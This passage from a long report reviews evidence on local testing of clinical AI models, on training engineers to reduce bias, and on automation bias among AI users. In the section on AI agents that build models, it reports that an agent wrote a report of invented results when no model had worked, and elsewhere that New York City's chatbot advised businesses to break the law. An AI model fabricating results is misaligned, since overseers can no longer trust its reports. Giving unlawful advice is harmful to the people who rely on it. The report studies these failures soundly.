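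Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for a few hours to spare staff, and Wong and colleagues recommend this. In the Boston data, muting alerts for eight hours lowered the AUC to 0.53, barely better than guessing. Tuttle and colleagues think early false alarms caused later alerts that mattered to be muted. A hospital should therefore test the alerts as staff will receive them, including any muting.

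These studies also looked for bias. Wong and colleagues compared AUCs by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major differences beyond those linked to how common sepsis was in each group. But a model can have a high AUC for a group and still miss many of its cases. In the Boston hospitals, the AUC was higher for patients under 34 (0.87) than for those over 69 (0.75), yet at a threshold of 25 the model caught only 35% of the younger group's cases and 67% of the older group's. The younger group had only 54 cases, so the 35% could be off by about 13 points, which is too little to explain the gap.

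### Eye screening in Thai clinics

A model can also be accurate but fit badly into the place where people use it. Google developed a system that checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand that were using the system. Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* describes the work as one of the first published studies of its kind.

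The difficulties came from conditions in the clinics. The system needed clear photographs, which are hard to take in a room that isn't dark enough, and an internet connection to analyse them. Poor lighting and slow connections affected the results and delayed the nurses' work. A test on good stored photographs would have missed these problems, because someone had already taken, selected and uploaded the pictures.

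The algorithm itself did well in a later Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*. Of the patients the system flagged, 79% had the condition, compared with 76% of those flagged by retina specialists. Of the patients it cleared, 95.5% did not have the condition, compared with 92.4% of those cleared by the specialists. The researchers still warned that any large screening programme has to take the clinics' surroundings and working routines into account. The two studies are compatible, because the earlier one mainly examined how the system fitted into nurses' work and the later one measured how often it was right.

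### New York City's business chatbot

Language models are harder to test this way, because users can ask them almost anything. New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023 as a "one-stop shop" for business owners. It was part of MyCity, a digital project that the New York City Comptroller later judged poorly managed in *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation*. Journalists at The Markup and THE CITY questioned the chatbot, and in March 2024 The Markup reported that the chatbot was advising businesses to break the law.

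Mayor Eric Adams admitted that some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot online, according to Fortune's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that officials improved some answers, seemed to narrow the range of questions it would answer, and added a warning not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice. The warning may have protected the city, but it did little to help a shop owner find out what the law required. The city took the chatbot down in early February 2026, under a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, nearly two years after the journalists' findings. Building its foundations cost nearly $600,000, according to Route Fifty's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

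A small test on the city's own questions would probably have shown whether the chatbot knew New York's rules for businesses, unlike a good score on a public benchmark (a standard set of test questions). If a chatbot gives a seriously wrong answer to one question in ten, 30 varied questions have about a 96% chance of exposing at least one. The testers only need to know the right answers, and many people in the city's departments did.

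The case is weaker evidence about harm, because these reports don't cover how many owners followed the bad advice or whether any worker or customer suffered as a result. They do show that the public can remain exposed to a serious fault long after a test finds it, if nobody with the power to withdraw the system does so.

### How many hospitals test their own models

Many American hospitals now say they test predictive models on local data. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), a report from the US government's health-technology office (ONC), found that 71% of hospitals used such models in 2024. Of those hospitals, 82% reported testing at least some of their models for accuracy, and 74% for bias. Fewer had tested all or most of their models, 71% for accuracy and 57% for bias, though the share for bias was up from 44% a year earlier.

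The averages don't show the large differences between types of hospital. The figures below appear to count hospitals that had tested all or most of their models.

| Type of hospital | Tested for accuracy | Tested for bias |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% |
| For-profit | 83% | 83% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 43% |

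An analysis covered in Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* found that hospitals that built their own models tested them more often than hospitals that used models from their record supplier. Its lead author, Paige Nong, told the University of Minnesota that hospitals with fewer resources buy off-the-shelf products, which may not suit their patients. Hospitals with the most reason to test their models therefore often don't test them.

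Useful testing is probably less common than the survey results imply. About half of the hospitals responded, usually through one senior technology manager, and a quick look at a few hundred records could count as a test. The question also covered data from "your hospital or health system", so a small rural hospital could answer yes if its parent company had tested the model on patients at a big city hospital.

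### Can small sites test reliably?

Some hospitals don't test because they have too few patients. Brown, Malin and Davis (2026), in *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, studied a model that predicts which patients will die or return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. It was in use at a large city hospital in Tennessee and two smaller ones in mainly rural areas. The researchers calculated how many patients each hospital would need to recalibrate the model, which means adjusting its probabilities to match local results. The city hospital needed 14,224 and had 42,303. The smaller hospitals needed 16,461 and 15,299 but had 3,187 and 905.

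Pooling the three hospitals' records didn't solve the problem, because the city hospital supplied between 88% and 97% of the patients and the adjustment suited that hospital. Duplicating the small hospitals' own records to get enough data worked for the larger of the two but not for the smaller, probably because the model fitted the quirks of a few patients. In a separate simulation, artificial patient records improved calibration, but nobody has shown that this would work at the two Tennessee hospitals.

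This is a strong objection to recalibrating at small sites but a weaker one to testing there, because detecting a serious failure takes far fewer patients. Suppose a small hospital has 100 sepsis cases and the model misses 67 of them, the same share as at Michigan. By the margin-of-error formula given earlier, the true share is probably between 58% and 76%. That is precise enough to reject a tool whose supplier promised it would catch most cases. But the sample could still be too small to test for bias. If ten of those 100 patients were Black, the margin of error for them would be about 29 percentage points, so the hospital could learn almost nothing about whether the model missed them more often.

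Shared testing services are the usual proposal for filling this gap. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* called for a network of laboratories that would test medical AI and publish the results. The Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, took up the idea and certified a first service. But Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* reported that the service would test models on nationally representative data and couldn't validate them locally. The coalition has since abandoned the planned network, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*.

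The American Heart Association has set up a laboratory to test heart-related AI models, partly to serve hospitals that can't run their own tests. Fierce Healthcare's *HLTH25* reports that the laboratory will look for groups of patients in its data that resemble a given hospital's. The developers pay for the reviews, which gives the laboratory a financial reason to please them. In August 2026 twelve large health systems formed a consortium to develop shared methods for testing diagnostic AI (ICT&health's *Twelve US health systems join forces to test diagnostic AI at scale* (2026)), though large systems already have the most patients to test on.

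A national average would be a poor guide for many hospitals. The nine hospitals that tested the first sepsis model measured AUCs from 0.54 to 0.72, and a hospital at the bottom of that range would have learned little from the average of about 0.65. Small hospitals would do better to pool results with similar hospitals, mainly to test for bias, and to run their own simple test for serious failure.

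### Do these tests prevent harm?

Some evidence suggests that sepsis alerts save lives. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used an alert system. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, also reported fewer deaths with a model other than Epic's. They think it may have helped that nurses received the alerts first and passed about 55% of them on to doctors.

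But these studies don't show whether testing alerts locally helps, because they don't compare hospitals that checked a model beforehand with hospitals that didn't. Their evidence about the alerts themselves is also uncertain, because hospitals that introduce an alert often improve their sepsis care in other ways at the same time. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026) makes this point about before-and-after studies. It also describes a study at five hospitals in which mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff confirmed an alert within three hours. Staff weren't assigned to respond quickly or slowly, so the patients who got a fast response may have differed from the others in other ways.

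Research on recalibration has a similar gap. *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in-hospital child mortality* tested a model called RISC-Malawi on new patients and found that its predictions were much too low. When the error is converted from the study's statistical scale to percentages, children given a 5% risk of dying had a real risk of about 11%. After recalibration, children in a further group who were given a 5% risk had a real risk of about 6%. This large improvement could matter if doctors use the predictions to decide which children get intensive care beds, but the study did not measure whether more children survived.

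Many researchers test a model at a new site but don't recalibrate it. *Risk prediction tools for pressure injury occurrence*, a review of reviews about models that predict bedsores, found no report of recalibration in any of the tests at new sites.

The history of Epic's sepsis model is the best sign that local testing can lead to improvements, since the second version addressed several faults that outside researchers had criticised in the first. But customers can be slow to switch. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study and nearly three after the new version came out, Epic told Wong and colleagues that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original.

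## Does training the people who build AI change what they build?

Some of the faults that hospitals found in Epic's first sepsis model came from its developers' choices, such as what to count as sepsis. Companies train builders, the engineers and data scientists who prepare data and train models, to make better choices. Experiments suggest that a short lesson or a code of ethics does little by itself. Builders do better when they have sound data and can see the model's results for each group while they work, though they still need to know enough to interpret those results.

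### What builders learn, and how

An engineer at the hiring vendor has to be able to tell when a sample is too small and when its labels are skewed, because the two problems need different fixes. She also has to know what each fairness measure counts and why two measures can conflict. Lessons often also cover past failures, such as the US health algorithm, and a professional code of ethics.

Some people study ethics at university. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a paper on how computer science students choose jobs, cites Embedded EthiCS, a programme that includes ethics across computer science courses. At work, training may be as brief as a reminder at the start of a project. A checklist can also prompt engineers at each stage, and a mentor can look through the dataset with them. Other exercises use scenarios, such as Value Cards, which *Evaluating Behavior Change Interventions for Responsible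 Data Science* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as having people weigh accuracy against fairness. Participants reported feeling more motivated afterwards, but this doesn't establish that they built anything differently.

Dong and colleagues use a model from psychology in which people change their behaviour only if they have capability, opportunity and motivation. A course mainly provides capability. The vendor's engineers may know the right correction and still not make it if they can't get better ratings from the call centres, or if their bonus depends on releasing the tool in June.

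Few researchers have tested any of this on working professionals. Only two of the 161 industry studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed included controlled experiments.

### A field experiment with about 400 engineers

The most informative experiment tested the software people wrote, not what they said about ethics. In *Biased Programmers?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked about 400 engineers to predict people's maths scores from the kind of biographical details found on a job application. Each engineer trained a model and applied it to 20,000 people who were not in the training data. The researchers knew everyone's real score because the records came from the OECD's international survey of adult skills. They randomly assigned the engineers to four groups.

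| Group | Training data | Extra help |
|---|---|---|
| Biased data (the control group) | A skewed sample | None |
| Representative data | A sample without the skew | None |
| Reminder | The skewed sample | A non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Reminder and guide | The skewed sample | The reminder, plus a short, jargon-free guide to correcting a skewed sample |

The skewed sample favoured people who fitted stereotypes about who is good at maths, which put women at a disadvantage. The researchers scored every model on a representative population. To check for bias, they gave each model pairs of people who were identical except for their gender. The engineers had good reason to try hard, because for most of them the task was graded homework, and freelancers competed for prizes. The researchers randomly varied the homework's pass mark and extra credit.

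Biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. Engineers with representative data built less biased models, but a third of that benefit came from the engineers working longer and responding more to incentives. Cowgill and colleagues explain that an extra hour of work achieves more when the data are good. Spending money on data can therefore also make staff more productive, and a bonus for fairness may do little if the data are poor.

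The reminder made the models more accurate, but mainly by reducing the variance of their errors (how widely the errors are scattered) and not by reducing bias. A standard formula separates the two:

average squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

Suppose a model underestimates four women's scores by 2, 6, 14 and 18 points. The average error is 10 points and the variance is 40, so the average squared error is 100 + 40 = 140. A more careful engineer's model might underestimate them by 8, 9, 11 and 12 points. The average squared error falls to 102.5, but the average error is still 10 points. A manager who looked only at overall accuracy could easily conclude that the reminder had dealt with the bias.

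The guide produced mixed results. One way to correct a skewed sample is to make scarce records count for more:

weight = share of the population / share of the sample

If women with high scores make up 24% of the population but only 6% of the sample, each of their records counts four times. (The reweighting described earlier instead aims to make good ratings equally common in every group.) Engineers who understood the guide did reduce bias, but most didn't follow its advice, and the result was worse models than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. A mistake in the correction could do harm. For example, an engineer who divided 6 by 24 instead of 24 by 6 would give high-scoring women a quarter of their normal weight and deepen the bias.

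Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) expected such problems. They wrote in their public registration of the experiment that programmers might not understand the techniques, might ignore them or might implement them incorrectly. The success of those who understood the guide is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose at random who received the guide, but not who understood it. Those who did may have been better engineers to begin with.

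Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or people with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased models, although some companies hope that a more diverse team will notice bias without any training. But men's errors tended to coincide with other men's, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's worked better than averaging two men's. If two models' errors have the same variance V and a correlation of r, the errors of their average have variance V × (1 + r) / 2. Averaging therefore removes a quarter of the variance when the correlation is 0.5 and half when it is zero.

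About 80% of the engineers were on a machine-learning course at a large research university. These students averaged only 1.2 years of experience, although 31% had already worked as software engineers at a household-name company. The 60 freelancers averaged 3.9 years. The researchers had originally planned to hire 200 developers, so the experiment provides less evidence about experienced professionals than they intended. Senior engineers might have made better use of the guide, and a course with exercises and feedback might have worked better than a document. The four-page summary leaves the effect sizes to a longer manuscript, so an employer can't use it to judge whether representative data would be worth the cost.

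Two features of the experiment probably made training look better than it would in many companies. The researchers scored the models on a representative population, so an engineer who corrected the skew could expect a better score. The hiring vendor's test data have the same gaps as its training data, so its engineers could ignore the problem and still get good results. The experiment's label was also sound, because a maths test result doesn't depend on a manager's opinion, so the engineers didn't have to work out that the recorded answer was itself unfair.

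### Codes of ethics and appeals to responsibility

Many companies ask developers to follow a code of ethics. One of the best known comes from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. In a 2018 experiment, *Does ACM's code of ethics change ethical decision making in software development?*, researchers gave 63 students and 105 professional developers moral dilemmas about software. The researchers found no evidence that the code influenced participants' decisions, according to *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

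With only 168 people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. If half of them saw the code, the margin of error for the difference between the groups on a single yes-or-no dilemma would be about 15 percentage points, so a real shift of 10 points could go unnoticed. Still, a company that relies on the code to prevent harm needs a bigger effect than that.

*Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) argues that developers need to deliberate about each product rather than consult a code of conduct. It also notes that some decisions, such as whether to build a tool at all, don't belong to developers. An engineer at the hiring vendor can question the managers' ratings, but probably can't cancel a product that the sales team has promised.

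Telling programmers that they are responsible seems to change what they intend to do. Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024), in *'It wasn't me'*, showed 263 American programmers one of two messages, chosen at random. One presented people as in charge of technology, and the other presented it as beyond human control. Programmers who read that people were in charge expressed a stronger intention to correct bias. The effect appeared mainly among programmers who were more comfortable with inequality between groups, while the others intended to correct bias whichever message they read.

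The study measured only what people intended to do, so it doesn't show whether the models they built would change. It also compared two opposite messages, so some of the difference may be because the fatalistic message discouraged people. A company that already tells its engineers they are responsible might gain less from repeating it.

### When builders have tools but not the knowledge to use them

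Fairness toolkits are software packages that calculate fairness measures and sometimes correct a model. They can save an engineer a lot of work, but she has to know which problem she is trying to solve. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), practitioners thought aloud as they used two popular toolkits. Nine participants regarded sex as a sensitive feature, and seven of them tried to reduce bias simply by removing or ignoring sensitive features. But a model can often infer sex from other details, as the résumé experiments showed.

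Some participants changed the problem to fit the software. Many functions in these toolkits work best with yes-or-no predictions, and one practitioner complained of finding little guidance for models that predict a number. Only two participants worried about the possible effects of changing the problem.

A fairness toolkit can miss bias in a hiring tool if an engineer simplifies the scores before checking them. Suppose the tool gives men an average score of 80 and equally able women an average of 70, and the engineer converts every score above 50 to "good" so that the toolkit will accept the data. If nearly everyone scores above 50, the toolkit will report almost no difference between the groups. But if recruiters interview only the 40 highest-ranked applicants, most of those will be men.

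An engineer who runs every available measure still has to understand them and decide which failures matter most in hiring. Dong and colleagues cite interviews in which toolkits made practitioners more aware of fairness but could also lead them to treat it as a checklist and overlook wider harms. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners also repeatedly misread or distrust the results of tools that explain a model's predictions. For example, an engineer might see that "career break" has little influence on the scores and conclude that the hiring model treats women fairly, even though several other features penalise them.

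### Help that appears while people work

Engineers take a course weeks or months before they have to make a decision, and they may not connect the two. In *JupyterLab in Retrograde*, Harrison, Bryson and colleagues (2024) tried giving advice at the moment of the decision instead. They added automatic notifications to JupyterLab, a program in which data scientists write and run code in small steps. The notifications pointed out columns such as race, possible proxies for them, patterns in missing data, and differences in a model's performance between groups.

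These notifications were hard to produce because data scientists often delete the race column early on, then delete incomplete rows and reuse the same names for new versions of the data. By the time they train a model, the current table no longer shows anyone's race. The researchers' software keeps track of each version, so it can match people in the test set to their original records and compare results by race even if the model never uses race.

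In the experiment, 51 data scientists built models to approve or reject loans. Some saw the notifications throughout, some only at the end, and some never. Those who saw them throughout were far less likely to use race or similar columns to make predictions. They were also more likely to fill in missing values rather than delete whole rows, and their models' performance differed less between racial groups. They were less comfortable putting their models into use, which is a healthy reaction to learning about a model's faults. Those who never saw the notifications didn't calculate the information in them themselves.

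The researchers compared performance using F1, which combines two figures from the hiring example:

F1 = 2 × PPV × (1 − FNR) / [PPV + (1 − FNR)]

A smaller gap in F1 is a good sign, but it doesn't mean the tool treats qualified people equally. In pool 2 of that example, the tool rejected 10% of qualified applicants from each group, yet F1 would be 0.90 for group A and 0.83 for group B. An engineer who saw only the F1 gap might try to fix an error rate that was already equal.

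Dong and colleagues had 12 data scientists build models to predict credit risk and income with no help, with a short story about unfair lending, or with Aequitas, a toolkit that checks models for bias. Both kinds of help led participants to take more steps to check for and reduce bias, and neither made the models less accurate. Aequitas improved the fairness measures more but took more mental effort, while the story motivated participants more. Participants who could identify with the disadvantaged group tended to respond more strongly.

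The comparison between the story and the toolkit is tentative because it involved only 12 people. Aequitas may also have had an advantage because it draws attention to fairness measures, and the researchers then judged the models on such measures. In both experiments the researchers chose the data and set the task, so neither shows whether builders would still respond after seeing many notifications.

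### AI agents that build models

Builders can now hand much of this work to AI agents, which write the code, train several models and keep the best one. Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026), in *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, tested whether fairness instructions improve the models such agents produce. Two agents, AIDE and MLZero, had to build models that recognise skin cancer in photographs. The agents trained the models on about 17,000 images with recorded skin tones, and the researchers tested them on 656 other images, balanced between light and dark skin. Each agent made seven attempts with each of four instructions.

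| Instruction | AIDE | MLZero |
|---|---|---|
| Build a model, with no mention of fairness | No checks or corrections for skin tone | No explicit corrections |
| Also "be fair towards skin tone" | No checks or corrections for skin tone | Reweighted the diagnoses, regardless of skin tone |
| Also keep the AUC gap between light and dark skin small | 3 of 7 models came with checks and attempted corrections | 2 of 7 reported results for each group |
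| Also consider methods such as reweighting | All 7 came with checks and corrections | 2 of 7 reweighted by skin tone |

More specific instructions changed the code, at least for AIDE, but didn't make the models fairer. For people with the darkest skin, the models often told harmless spots from cancers about as well as guessing (an AUC close to 0.5), even when their images were given more weight in training. Models designed by human experts were more accurate and fairer. One of them, trained on images with duplicates and noisy pictures removed, was much fairer than any model the agents built.

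The researchers also had to fix a bug in AIDE that, in some runs, led it to write a report with invented results when no model had worked. Both agents used OpenAI models from spring 2025, and newer ones may well do better. But a builder who supervises an agent has to know how to confirm that the code ran and how to recalculate each group's results from the saved predictions, because a convincing report can describe a model that doesn't exist.

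### Does training matter more than data, incentives and defaults?

The case for putting data first rests mainly on the experiment with 400 engineers, where representative data reduced bias more reliably than a reminder or a guide. Deadlines and incentives matter too. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of software developers, 14 of the 22 who prioritised deadlines said this interfered with ethical considerations. Only about a third of all respondents said they always understood how their code affected users. Dong and colleagues also cite interviews with 35 practitioners who had little reason to use fairness tools when their performance reviews ignored the results. More training won't give these people more time or a reason to use what they learn.

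The argument for training is that people have to choose better data. *Behavior Matters* (2024) argues that changing data scientists' algorithms and models can't solve the problem alone. In the health algorithm, the better label was already in the records, but somebody had to realise that spending was a poor measure of illness. Similarly, automatic notifications can show that women get lower scores, but an engineer has to find out whether the managers' ratings are to blame.

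Correcting bias is still a matter of trial and error, as Biderman and colleagues point out, and this also limits what training can teach. A course that teaches a standard fix will sometimes teach the wrong one, so it is more useful for builders to practise diagnosing a fault, trying a correction and checking its effect on each group.

The hiring vendor should therefore spend first on a better label and on enough test cases for each group. It should automatically show engineers the results for each group whenever they train a model, and give them time to act on those results. Training is still worth paying for, but mainly to help engineers understand the results and question the label, which a yearly ethics lecture would do poorly.

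The vendor can also test its own course by training a randomly chosen half of its engineers in March and the rest in June. Between the two sessions, it could give everyone a practice dataset from which it had secretly removed most of the records of highly rated women, then compare the two groups' models on a complete test set. A small company could detect only large effects. If eight of ten trained engineers corrected the fault and only three of ten untrained ones did, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about 7% of the time even if the training had no effect. The vendor could repeat the test with the next group of recruits, using a different fault so that nobody could pass on the answer.

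## Does training the people who use AI help them catch its mistakes?

Even with better data and better-trained engineers, a hiring tool will sometimes rank a strong applicant 180th, and only the recruiter can then correct the mistake. Employers therefore teach staff AI literacy, the knowledge and skills to use AI systems in an informed way and recognise their risks. The law can also require support for AI literacy, as the next section explains. Courses usually cover how a model produces its answers, how to word requests and how to check the results. In experiments, people who had taken such courses still accepted wrong answers, and general warnings sometimes led people to reject good answers as well as wrong ones. Warnings about particular cases look more promising.

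### Why people accept wrong advice

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning. The review's clearest example is an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With a wrong suggestion, the least experienced radiologists' share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20%. Experience reduced the drop but didn't prevent it, as the most experienced radiologists' share still fell from 82% to 46%.

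The researchers had made up the suggestions, so these figures may not hold for a real product. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found a much smaller drop among people who read X-rays. Wrong feedback lowered students' accuracy by 9.6% and qualified radiographers' by 4.3%.

### Why rejecting more advice isn't enough

The goal of training is selective reliance, which means accepting an AI tool's correct advice and rejecting its wrong advice. A recruiter could avoid automation bias completely by ignoring the tool, but would then lose the benefit of its good advice. Training can make people more careful and still not help them rely on the tool selectively.

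Suppose a tool advises a recruiter whether to interview each of 100 applicants, and 80 of its recommendations are correct. The choice is yes or no, so the recruiter makes an error by rejecting correct advice or by following wrong advice. The table compares the recruiter's decisions before training, after a general warning that AI makes mistakes, and after training that improves their judgement.

| | Before training | After a general warning | After better training |
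|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (out of 80) | 72 | 68 | 74 |
| Right advice rejected | 8 | 12 | 6 |
| Wrong advice followed (out of 20) | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Total errors | 20 | 20 | 14 |

After the warning, the recruiter catches four more of the tool's mistakes but rejects four more good recommendations, so the total number of errors stays at 20. The recruiter would also have made 20 errors by approving everything unread.

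The warning looks selective if one considers only the rates. The recruiter now follows 40% of the wrong advice instead of 60%, and 85% of the right advice instead of 90%. But there is four times as much right advice, so a small loss there cancels a large gain elsewhere. In general, a warning reduces the number of errors only if

(1 − a) × W > a × R

where a is the share of advice that is right, W is the fall in how often people follow wrong advice, and R is the fall in how often they follow right advice. If the tool is right 80% of the time, W has to be more than four times R. If it is right 95% of the time, W has to be more than 19 times R. General warnings are therefore more likely to backfire as tools improve.

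The total also gives equal weight to both kinds of error, though they are rarely equally bad in hiring. The company should decide openly how to weigh them rather than leave that to the wording of a warning.

### When warnings backfire

An experiment with Estonian high-school students produced a result close to the second column. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 students eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, half of which were wrong. Beforehand, 19 randomly chosen students had read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. The others had read only a short general introduction.

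| | Short introduction | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Correct advice ignored | 19.1% | 36.8% |

The small fall in how often students accepted wrong answers could easily be due to chance, but the rise in how often they ignored correct ones is less likely to be (p = 0.025). Students who read the full text made about 3.4 mistakes of either kind in eight puzzles, compared with 3.0 for the others.

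The experiment was small, and students spent only about four minutes on the text on average, so it provides little evidence about the effect of a proper course. Puppart and Aru also cite earlier experiments in which short texts did help. One of those texts warned people that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar data, which gave them a clue about when to doubt it.

Telling people to be sceptical doesn't show them which advice is wrong. In *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), 131 people sorted geometric shapes or judged whether pictures were real, with AI advice that became less accurate partway through. Those told to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice did worse than those given neutral instructions.

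Expertise can also lead people to reject an AI's correct advice. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the tutors gave the wrong answer about 70% of the time and the others about 80%. But the tutors also overruled more of the AI's correct advice, and with its help they scored about 72% overall, against 76% for the others. Both groups scored below the 80% they would have got by copying the AI every time.

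An employer that judges a course by how many AI mistakes staff catch afterwards should therefore also count how much good advice they reject.

### Trained doctors still follow wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors. All had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write requests and evaluate the answers critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. A random half saw the original recommendations. The other half saw a version in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six.

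According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, their final choice, and sensible next steps. Those who saw the unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those who saw the planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8.3 to 19.7. The adjusted gap in how often doctors chose the right main diagnosis was 18.3 points.

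These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If those three caused the whole gap, the doctors' scores on them must have been about 28 points lower. The doctors had also chosen to consult the advice. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants did so.

Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course worked. Untrained doctors might have done just as well when they saw the planted errors, or worse. The trial does show that doctors can still be misled by AI errors after 20 hours of training, which is a good reason not to treat a course certificate as a safeguard.

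### Warnings about particular cases

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a second trial by a team at the same university, tested whether warnings would help doctors trained to use AI do better. The team gave 72 of these doctors six cases with recommendations from a newer version of ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations again contained planted, clinically significant errors, and this time every doctor was given the flawed recommendations.

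A randomly chosen group also saw two kinds of cue. One was ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, meant to give the doctors realistic expectations. The other was a numerical accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation, based on the average of ratings from three language models of different families. Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

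This is encouraging because the score would also have fallen if the cues had made doctors reject good advice. A light that changes from case to case can show doctors where to look, unlike a reminder that AI makes mistakes. But the doctors saw both cues together, so the trial can't show how much the light contributed. The earlier trial also involved different doctors and a different version of ChatGPT, so the benefit can't be subtracted from the 14-point gap found there.

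Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other models to spot. The researchers wrote them, so the three rating models had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. In ordinary use, models may have learned the same error from similar training data, and the light would then turn green for a wrong answer. A hiring company would face the same risk if it asked a second chatbot to check a ranking that penalised career breaks. Before relying on such a light, the company should test how often the light turns green for bad advice in its own cases.

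### What happens when some people get no training

To measure the effect of training, researchers need to compare trained users with similar people who use the same AI without training. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes a workplace experiment that made this comparison possible. Its 758 participants were consultants at Boston Consulting Group, and their performance could affect their bonuses. Some worked without AI, some used GPT-4, and some used GPT-4 after receiving videos and documents on how to use it effectively.

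Half of the consultants developed ideas for a new shoe, a task GPT-4 could do well. The rest had to work out which of a company's brands had the most potential, a problem designed so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interview notes contained details that changed the answer.

| Result on the brand problem | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training materials |
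|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average time in minutes | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Rating for clear and persuasive reasoning (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The training materials slightly improved the quality of the shoe ideas but didn't protect consultants from GPT-4's mistakes. They may have made consultants more prone to those mistakes, since the group given the materials did 11 points worse than the other AI group, but this is only weak evidence (p is between 0.08 and 0.10). By a rough calculation, the plausible effect ranges from a loss of 22 points to a gain of one, so a worthwhile benefit is unlikely.

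The people with the most wrong answers also wrote the recommendations rated most persuasive, so a manager who checks only whether a report reads well won't notice the errors. But these training materials taught people to use the tool, and a course on checking its answers might have worked better. The experiment also used GPT-4 from spring 2023, and current models may get this particular task right.

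*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. Of these, 76 had attended a two-hour workshop where they practised predicting whether a request would get a useful answer, judging the answer and trying again if necessary. Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested request, and half of these requests left out important information.

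Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 52% of the poor requests, compared with 67% for the others. They accepted 74% of the good requests, compared with 79% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. When they used a poor request, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They were also better at telling adequate answers from inadequate ones, and their final answers were modestly better.

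This is the selective pattern that training should produce, and practice with feedback may explain it. The evidence is weaker than that from a randomised trial because the school assigned whole classes by timetable. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and they may have been less diligent than those who took it. The test also covered vague requests and incomplete answers, which are easier to spot than a plausible but false statement about a job applicant.

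In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tried a more playful kind of training with 274 American adults. Some played a language model as it learned to predict words, imitate good answers and win human approval. The others watched a video about the history of AI. Everyone then dealt with a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money from them without naming a cause, or promoted a particular hotel.

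People who had done the role-play had 42% lower odds of being persuaded than the video group. Odds aren't the same as probability, so if half of the video group gave in, about 37% of the role-play group would have. The result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045), and the researchers tested people immediately after the exercise.

It is unclear whether the role-play made people more selective. The role-play group gave in less often in all three situations, including the charity appeal. Among those who paid, the role-play group gave more to charity than the video group ($72 against $63 on average) and less to the chatbot with no stated cause ($43 against $61). This pattern is consistent with greater selectivity, but the averages leave out everyone who refused, so they may compare different kinds of people. Resisting persuasion is also a different skill from finding an error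 in a ranking.

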